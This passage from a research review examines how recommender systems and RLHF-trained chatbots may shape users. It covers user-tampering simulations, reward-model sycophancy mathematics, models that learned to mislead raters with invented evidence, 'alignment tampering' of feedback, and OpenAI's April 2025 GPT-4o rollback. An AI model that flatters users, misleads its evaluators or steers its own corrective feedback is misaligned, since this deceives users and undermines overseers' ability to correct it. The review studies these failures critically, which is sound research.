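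The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Among conservatives, for instance, the share of liberal videos watched fell by 12 percentage points, about as much as if they had picked at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect shifts in opinion as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. There were only two such shifts, both in the third experiment: 0.03 among conservatives, and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The fourth experiment assigned people fixed sequences of videos. People whose videos grew steadily more extreme changed their opinions no more than people whose videos stayed at one level.

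The videos themselves could persuade people. Moderates who began with a conservative video and then got slanted suggestions ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. This makes it less likely that the experiments used weak material or a poor measure of opinion. Their main limitation is that they were short. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of exposure, effects on small groups of susceptible people, or effects of earlier versions of YouTube's algorithm. The recommendations in the experiments also didn't adapt to each viewer's history, which a real recommender could use to learn what works on a particular person.

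Together, the experiments make it unlikely that recommenders quickly transform most people's politics. They don't rule out modest shifts in particular opinions, mainly among people already inclined that way, or effects that build up over years. Political opinions may be harder to change than tastes in entertainment or habits of use, because people hold many of them firmly and hear about politics from many other sources.

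### The sleep-reminder campaign

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign by one of China's largest short-video apps to reduce late-night viewing. The campaign shows how a recommender can respond to an attempt to correct its effects. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly clips telling viewers to go to sleep. The app normally scores every video for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones. For a week in spring 2022, it added a bonus to the clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The bonus ended for each user once the app had shown them one of the clips.

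The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. Late-night use was 14.75% higher and total use 2.18% higher in the group with the bonus, even though only 18% of that group received a reminder, compared with about 2% of the others. The increase in late-night use shrank after the campaign but was still 3.6% in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender new data about its users' tastes. Before the campaign, the system rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it collected little evidence that they would. The bonus led the system to show users these videos, some users responded, and the system updated its estimates of their preferences. It then recommended more videos of related kinds after the bonus had ended.

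On this reading, the system discovered preferences that people already had. Luo and colleagues considered other explanations. The effect lasted for weeks and changed the mix of videos across many categories, whereas the effect of merely persuasive or novel clips should have faded soon after they stopped and stayed close to their subject. The clips might also have worked as advertisements that gave people a taste for celebrities. To test this, the researchers separated what the system recommended from the share of recommendations that users watched. The recommendations shifted most toward categories that celebrity fans tend to watch, but users watched a larger share of recommendations in almost every category, with no significant tilt toward those ones. An advertisement for celebrities should have produced such a tilt, whereas better matching of videos to people would produce a general rise.

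The researchers also expected the largest effects among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had the most left to learn about those users. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The researchers accept that the clips may have made some people like the app more in general, although time spent on its live broadcasts, which a separate system handles, did not rise.

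Habit is harder to dismiss than they suggest. They argue that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns and not rearrange the feed, but a person can get used to watching at 3 a.m. while the system also learns what to show her then. After the sixth week, late-night use was still measurably higher but total use was not, as one might expect if some people had got used to staying up. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, gives separate evidence that such habits form. People who were paid to use social media less for a time still used it less after the payments stopped. That experiment concerned social media use as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the habit comes from the ranking.

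A more basic difficulty is that discovering a taste and creating one leave nearly the same record. In both cases, a user watches something unfamiliar and then watches more of the same kind. To tell them apart, researchers would need a measure of what the user wanted beforehand that didn't come from her viewing. Luo and colleagues had no such measure, and they did not ask whether users were glad of the extra viewing. Discovery remains the more plausible explanation for the changes in the feed, since a single short clip is unlikely to transform anyone's tastes.

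The campaign still shows how continual correction can fail. The company noticed a harm and intervened, but the recommender kept optimizing for engagement and used people's responses to the intervention as new data. So the correction made the harm worse, perhaps without changing what anyone wanted.

### Clicks and stated preferences

A feed can also serve people badly by exploiting reactions they already have. Milli and colleagues asked their Twitter users, for each tweet they had been shown, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. Apparently the algorithm could hold people's attention partly with political posts they would rather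 not have seen.

Lerman (2026) offers an explanation in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. Clicks and viewing times mostly record fast, emotional reactions, which are easier to predict than considered judgments. A system that learns from these records favours whatever provokes quick reactions, and those reactions become its next training data. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, but its first step fits the Twitter results and doesn't require anyone's preferences to change.

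This matters for correction because people can report a gap between what they click and what they want. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that used such reports. From the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, they kept the ten the user most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility toward the user's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

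Asking people what they want would therefore correct some of the faults of clicks, but a user who had come to enjoy hostile posts through long exposure would, like Bob the conspiracy theorist, ask for more of them. The survey took place at a single moment, so it can't show whether months of algorithmic ranking had changed what users said they wanted. The chronological feed isn't free of the algorithm's influence either, since Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them.

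### Does changing people raise the score?

The claim that recommenders change people because doing so helps them meet their training objective rests mainly on simulation. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans (2023) use the term "user tampering" for a recommender manipulating users' opinions as part of a policy to maximize long-term engagement. In their simulation, a Q-learning recommender of political content consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations so that later ones, which matched the induced views, would succeed more reliably. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender also changed its users more under some training methods than others, an example of auto-induced distributional shift.

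Simulations like these can show that an ordinary training method will find an influence strategy when one exists, but not that one exists on a real platform, because the programmers decide how exposure changes the simulated users and how those changes affect what they click. Both assumptions need evidence from real people.

The X experiments found small effects that give some support to the assumption that exposure changes people. There is almost no support in them for the assumption that the system benefits from those changes. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on, engagement rose and opinions became more conservative, but livelier posts could have caused both. The experiment also doesn't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. This may have been a by-product of predicting engagement. The researchers also note that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences,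 but an earlier study had found a tilt toward right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company.

In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, feelings toward the other party changed, but the number of daily sessions, the time spent on X and the rates of liking and reposting showed no significant differences. Hostile posts also drew no more engagement than milder political ones. If making people more hostile does not increase engagement, maximizing engagement would not favor it. But the experiment lasted only a week, and its sample may have been too small to detect a slight increase. A company with hundreds of millions of users can detect and pursue much smaller increases than outside researchers can.

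Companies may also select algorithms that influence users without training a system to plan ahead. According to Milli and colleagues, platforms run randomized trials of ranking algorithms to find those that keep users coming back. Such trials may favour a version that happens to build a habit or narrow people's interests, much as copying the best learners favoured influence in Krueger and colleagues' simulations. Longer trials give changes in users more time to affect the result. No experiment described here tested whether platforms have selected algorithms because of such changes.

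### What a field test would need

A convincing test would have to measure people's wants separately from their behaviour on the platform. Researchers could ask participants what they want to see and what they value before they use the recommender, and ask again after they have used it and then all spent some weeks on the same neutral feed. The system probably changed participants' wants if the new ones appeared only after they used it and lasted through the weeks on the neutral feed, but it probably discovered an existing preference if they had wanted the new content from the start.

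The test would also have to measure whether the change in users increases engagement. After the period of exposure, researchers could give all participants fresh accounts with the same followed sources and the same recommendations, then compare how much each group used them. Fresh accounts matter because a system can also hold someone's attention better by learning more about her, without changing what she wants. If the exposed group still engaged more with an identical feed, the extra engagement would come from the change in the users themselves.

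Even this would show only that an incentive exists. To test whether recommenders learn to exploit it, a platform could train two of them on separate groups of users, one counting only the present reward and the other counting rewards over several months. If the second had learned to influence people, its users might engage less at first and more later, once it had changed them. The two would need separate training data, since Luo and colleagues warn that a shared model can carry what it learns from one group into its recommendations for another. Finding no difference would not rule out influence by either system, because a recommender trained only on the present reward can also learn to influence users in ways that raise that reward immediately.

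Such a test would need a large sample. In the X experiment, about 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed were enough to detect a shift of 0.12 standard deviations. Detecting a shift a quarter as large with the same confidence would take sixteen times as many people, or about 19,000. If only 24% of users start on a chronological feed, researchers would have to recruit about 80,000 to find them. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough people for their experiments, and think a few thousand may be near the limit for studies that take as much of participants' time as theirs did.

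Only the platforms can easily reach that many people, and only they can retrain their recommenders and inspect the scores. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help, which avoided the doubts raised by research done in partnership with a platform but left them with a smaller sample and mostly self-reported compliance. A company that ran the full test would be investigating its own product and deciding what outsiders could see.

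## How does training on raters' comparisons produce flattery?

A chatbot trained with RLHF learns from people's deliberate choices, whereas recommenders learn mainly from what people click and watch. Many of the people making these choices are paid raters who gain nothing from being flattered. Training can still make the chatbot more flattering if their choices lean even slightly toward agreement.

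Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that she thinks it does. The chatbot drafts two answers, one agreeing with her and one explaining that muscle cannot turn into fat. A rater records which answer is better but not why. If some raters pick the first answer because it sounds kinder, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

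### How optimization multiplies a small bias

Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when optimizing against a reward model increases agreement with a false belief. They start from the chatbot as it is before reinforcement learning, called the base model. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees with it and 0 for an answer that corrects it, and let $r$ be the reward model's score. The number $\beta$ is the strength of the optimization. The larger it is, the further training may move the chatbot away from the base model in pursuit of reward. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The share of agreeing answers therefore changes by

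$$P_{\text{trained}}(A=1)-P_{\text{base}}(A=1)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(A,\;e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}.$$

The denominator, the average of $e^{\beta r}$, is always positive, and the covariance is positive if answers that agree with the false belief also tend to have a large $e^{\beta r}$. So agreement grows exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among the highly rewarded ones.

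Suppose that 40% of the base model's answers about muscle and fat agree with the user, and that agreeing earns a reward of 1 while correcting earns 0. At an optimization strength of 1, training multiplies the weight of the agreeing answers by $e$, about 2.72, and leaves the weight of the others unchanged. The new share of agreeing answers is

$$\frac{0.4\times 2.72}{0.4\times 2.72+0.6\times 1}\approx 0.64,$$

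or 64%. At a strength of 2 it is 83%.

A much smaller rater bias than in this example can still produce flattery. If raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the usual formula for reward models gives that answer a reward about 0.2 points higher. The share of agreeing answers then rises from 40% to 45% at a strength of 1, but to 83% at a strength of 10. The effect also depends on how often the base model agrees. If it agreed in only 1% of its answers, a one-point reward at a strength of 1 would raise that to 2.7%, so optimization at that strength adds little agreement when the base model already corrects the error reliably.

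The average reward doesn't always determine whether optimization increases or decreases agreement. Suppose that agreeing always earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and one in ten, which is unusually clear, earns 5. Corrections then earn 0.5 on average, so weak optimization increases agreement. But at an optimization strength of 1, the clear corrections make up most responses, and agreement falls from its initial 40% to about 10%.

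Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models trained on human comparisons favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt for the models to score. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a separate chatbot write several answers to each prompt and selected the highest-scoring one. On the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, the selected answer agreed with the user more often as the number of answers grew. On the other prompts it agreed less often, so the same procedure made the chatbot more truthful.

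These results match the direction the theory predicts, but the 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. The researchers had instructed the generator to support the user in one set of answers and to put accuracy first in the other, so the reward models may have given higher scores to an encouraging tone as well as to agreement.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is

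$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing and the correcting answers. In the muscle example the penalty is 1, which cancels the reward for agreeing and keeps the share at 40%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more than the base model does, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training.

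The penalty is a theoretical result, and Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it. To use it, developers would have to know which of the users' beliefs are false. They would also need a detector for agreement, which people often imply rather than state, and the optimizer could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues do cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward when selecting among several answers.

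### How much do raters favour agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence about raters. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human comparisons and used GPT-4 to describe them on 23 features, such as truthfulness or agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a rater had preferred the answer. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

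Sharma and colleagues also used 266 misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers who compared the explained corrections with the endorsements also usually chose the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts and did not let the workers look anything up.

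Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against this reward model, while others decreased when the researchers used it to pick the best of several answers. The chatbot was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters' comparisons cannot be the only cause.

Later work has narrowed the claim about raters. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to assess both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had sampled, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The two answers were equally agreeable in the remaining pairs. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena,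 a public site where users compare two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries.

The gap was often largest when users were right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 points in the Anthropic data and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

These figures count against the idea that people generally reward flattery, but they don't show that training on such data is safe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on it. They also note that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. The formula of Shapira and colleagues implies that strong optimization can turn even a small bias toward agreeing with false beliefs into a large one.

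### Raters who approved wrong answers

A model can also win approval by making a wrong answer look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after RLHF on questions about long stories and on programming problems. The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program. They had 3 minutes for each question or 10 minutes for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

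After RLHF, the raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Raters accepted 65.1% of wrong answers in one version of the reading task, up from 41.0%, and 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence that raters found convincing. They also wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the few tests raters tried.

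Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that errors in the set-up may explain much of the result. The training program had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model never saw the stories. A model trained this way could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When the researchers reran one version of the reading task with the full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model.

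They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, in which the program had cut about a third of the prompts short. They also do not dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The raters in the original study did become worse at spotting errors, but it is now doubtful that ordinary RLHF would have had the same effect. The corrected run suggests that when the model and its judge both have the facts, being right can be an easier way to score well than misleading the judge. The risk of misleading answers is probably greatest on tasks where one of them lacks the facts.

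### When the model writes both answers

Raters choose only between answers the model has written, so they can reward a quirk they don't care about. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies the case where a model's quirk tends to appear in its better answers. Raters pick those answers for their quality, but their choices don't show why, so the reward model gives points for the quirk too. In this process, which the paper calls alignment tampering, a model influences the comparisons that are supposed to correct it.

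To demonstrate the effect, the researchers deliberately trained a small model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it tended to write either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36% to 1.3%.

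RLHF raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from about 19% to 100%. Yet when Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of similar answers in which only one mentioned "AI", it chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time.

Hahm and colleagues also built in other quirks, including brand promotion, sexist claims and an interest in self-preservation, and these became more common when a reward model picked the best of several answers. When answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, the keyword did not spread. They leave open whether quirks become correlated with answer quality in ordinary training. Flattery plausibly could, since a chatbot's warmest answers may also be its most careful ones, but they did not test it.

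Hahm and colleagues tried to correct the reward model by retraining it over five rounds, each time adding comparisons of answers from the best model so far. In the second and third rounds, the keyword spread about as fast as in the first. By the fifth round it spread much less, but the answers also improved more slowly. The new comparisons helped because nearly every answer now contained the keyword, so it no longer separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

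### How firmly do raters hold their choices?

Raters may also not know their own preferences well. Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people fail to notice that someone has switched the option they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for it by recruiting 50 people online to compare AI answers, as RLHF raters do. Each participant judged 20 pairs. In four cases, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the participant's choice and asked for a justification.

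Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four. In 21% of cases, the justification described features of the answer the participant had not chosen. In about 35%, it matched the answer they had chosen, so some people seem to have remembered their reasons without noticing the switch, or without mentioning it. Most of the other justifications were too vague to classify.

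The 91% is not an error rate for training data, because the swap came after the choice, when an ordinary rating system would already have recorded the participant's real preference. Participants also saw only one answer while explaining their choice, which made the switch harder to spot. Still, the experiment suggests that many raters have no firm idea of why they prefer one unfamiliar text to another. Wu cites earlier experiments in which false feedback about people's choices changed their later choices between faces and their voting intentions, but did not test whether a chatbot could shift raters' preferences this way.

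Unreliable choices can damage a reward model without developers noticing. Wu trained two reward models on the Anthropic data after reversing some of the raters' choices at random. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, but reversing about 16% halved its average margin between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The larger model's margin halved at about 33%. With half of the choices reversed, picking the highest-scoring of many answers worked no better than picking at random, although the chosen answer's score kept rising with the number of candidates. Unlike these random reversals, flattery would push choices in one direction, which a reward model could learn.

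### Better raters, explicit rules and AI judges

Developers can reply that these studies mostly involve hurried, unaided people, and that better raters, explicit rules or AI judges would reward flattery less. Several results support this reply. The small gap in Community Alignment suggests that it matters who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. Wen and colleagues found that wrong answers from models trained on actual correctness misled raters far less often. Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 reward model less favourable to sycophantic answers by adding a request for truthfulness to the text it scored. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or AI oversight, which could avoid raters' biases.

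However, an AI judge works from a description of a good answer, and that description may reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had the model Claude Opus write grading rules for 20 qualities, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rules for supportiveness gave credit to answers that "validate their views". They then trained some copies of a small model on these rules and others on rules for the opposite qualities. The first group wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to produce a difference. Qualities chosen at random sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

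AI judges can also change their choices under pressure. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them they had preferred the one they had rejected. Nine almost always objected. But when Wu said the rejected answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

Developers can also choose whose conversations each person rates. A rater may favour an agreeing answer because she shares the user's false belief, and she is most likely to share it if she wrote the question herself. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from people who wrote the prompts makes chatbots more sycophantic than training on ratings from independent raters. They did not test this, but it matters for commercial assistants because users who press thumbs-up are rating answers to their own questions.

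## What happened when ChatGPT was trained on thumbs-up ratings in April 2025?

ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on those presses to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published two accounts of how its checks had let the update through.

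### From rollout to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Staff spent the next two days watching usage and user feedback, and by Sunday they could clearly see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

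Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. This reduced much of the effect without any retraining. The next day OpenAI began returning all users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. On 29 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, 2025).

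In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It published its longer account on 2 May.

### How a new signal can weaken an old one

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added the thumbs signal, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

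OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the total reward is a weighted average of two signals, and that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 2 points higher on thumbs. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$, the flattering answer's advantage is

$$-(1-w)+2w = 3w-1.$$

With a weight of 0.1, the advantage is −0.7, so training discourages flattery. Raising the weight to 0.4 makes the advantage +0.2, so training encourages flattery even though the primary signal still penalizes it just as much. The covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues shows that strong optimization can turn a small advantage into a large change in behaviour.

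Changes that each look harmless can together have the same result. If flattery starts 0.5 points behind and each of three changes adds 0.2, any two leave it behind, but all three put it 0.1 ahead. A company that tested each change separately would find no problem until it combined them.

It is still unknown how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It added that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes two employees who stressed different causes. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. The success of Sunday's prompt change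 doesn't settle the question, because a new instruction can also suppress a fault that came from training.

It is unclear how new the signal was. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, was surprised that the company had apparently never trained on thumbs ratings in this way before, since it had collected them for years. But in its first account, OpenAI describes the ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, so the update may have changed their form or weight. To separate the effects of the different changes in the update, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time. It reports no such comparison in either account.

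### What the checks found before launch

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared datasets | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model came across as helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's principles | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
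| Sycophancy test | Nothing, because the launch process had no such test | None |

OpenAI's safety tests focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable with ordinary users. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but none of this work was yet part of the launch process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

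OpenAI therefore had to weigh its testers' vague unease against good results from the automated tests and the A/B test. It went with the results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was giving those results more weight than the testers' judgment. That is easier to see in hindsight, since testers may often dislike a change of tone that turns out to be harmless. A specific test for sycophancy would have given the testers evidence for their concern.

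In the A/B test, some users received the new model while others kept the old one, and the company compared how the two groups responded. The test was a less independent check than it appears, because it counted users' thumbs ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. The test's other measures, side-by-side preferences and usage, also mostly record whether people like what they get.

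Suppose two checks each miss a fault 20% of the time. Both miss it only 4% of the time if their misses are unrelated, but near 20% if the second check relies on the same judgement as the first and so misses the same faults. The problem is worse with flattery, because a model that becomes better at pleasing users will do better in the test. The test can still catch faults that users dislike, such as confusing answers. A company that uses the test to choose between candidate models also creates an outer selection loop that favours whichever candidate pleases people most, like the loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

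All of this could have happened without the update changing anyone's lasting preferences. Users may have enjoyed each flattering answer just as they would have a year earlier, so the April update is a case of feedback gaming by swaying judgements of single outputs.

### Correction from outside the ratings

People who trust continual correction can fairly claim the episode as a success. Users noticed the failure, and OpenAI reversed the update about five days after the rollout began. The company didn't need a better training signal first, because its staff read users' written complaints and acted on them. Users can explain in a complaint that the model praises bad ideas, whereas a thumbs-down records only that someone disliked an answer.

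The faulty model did well on OpenAI's own measurements, and the company corrected it only after releasing it to about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model's thumbs ratings also fell after launch. If they did, a larger or longer A/B test might have caught the problem. If people kept pressing thumbs-up while complaints mounted, more data of the same kind would only have made the company more confident in the model.

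The flattery was also easier to notice and complain about because it was crude and arrived overnight, so users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch, and if the same amount of flattery had arrived in small steps, users would not have seen such a contrast. The April episode is good evidence that people can correct a sudden, obvious change, but it is little evidence about whether they would correct a gradual one, which they would have time to get used to.

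### The promised changes

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates and said it would announce even subtle updates.

The promise about announcements is the easiest to check, and there is evidence that OpenAI has acted on it. In February 2026, for example, the company published a release note for a small change to the style of GPT-5.2 Instant. Promises to block releases are harder to verify because the public wouldn't know about a blocked launch unless the company mentioned it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that can hold back a model's use inside the company, but OpenAI introduced them after a security incident.

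When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers in targeted tests had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The measurements on real conversations fill a gap in the April A/B test because they track whether answers were sycophantic, not merely whether people liked them. All these figures come from OpenAI itself, and they depend on what its graders count as sycophancy. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, still cited them as the measure of OpenAI's progress.

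Later tests have focused on related harms. In October 2025 OpenAI published evaluations of how ChatGPT handles emotional reliance and mental distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the default ChatGPT models of August 2026, has sections on mental health and factual errors but none on sycophancy. In long simulated conversations designed to be difficult, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with the policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. On self-harm, compliance fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant decline.

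OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online tests. As in April 2025, reassuring results from real use outweighed a warning from another test. But the 2026 online tests checked for bad responses, which is better evidence than popularity, and the simulated conversations overstate how often failures occur in ordinary use. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects more broadly that OpenAI's wellbeing tests measure whether an answer broke a policy, not whether it helped the user.

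Outside evidence about current models is limited and mixed. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports a study in which researchers in Cincinnati and Texas got chatbots to repeat obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, by pushing back several times. The University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes since the study. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* found some users complaining that the flattery was as bad as ever, though the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise.

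### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers, although it did worse than GPT-5 on OpenAI's sycophancy test. In April, complaints had instead led OpenAI to withdraw a flattering update.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user who had named the chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another called the sudden loss a blow to a creative business. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to refer to users' rights, but not significantly more likely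 to use the language of grief. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public.

A larger study, Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covers the protest up to March 2026. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts and used a language model to sort them. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29% cited users' rights, and 28% cited the lack of an equal substitute. A post could count under two of these headings.

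OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the decision on 29 January (OpenAI, 2026). It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how many people might have wanted it, since it was no longer the default and free users had lost access. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on people who tried to recreate the model for themselves.

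Some observers think the system had shaped these users, whose feedback was meant to correct it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety problem. An OpenAI employee expressed a similar view more harshly in a post that Yiwen Wu quotes, calling GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoping that it would die soon.

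Ordinary preference also explains much of the protest. People object when a company withdraws a tool they have learned to use, and some of the complaints were about performance. One English-speaking user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, found that the new model struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. Someone who had always wanted a patient listener may have found one in GPT-4o, while people who disliked its manner had no reason to join the campaign. Neither study of the posts measured what GPT-4o's defenders wanted before they used it, so the posts don't show whether the model created their preferences or satisfied ones they already had.

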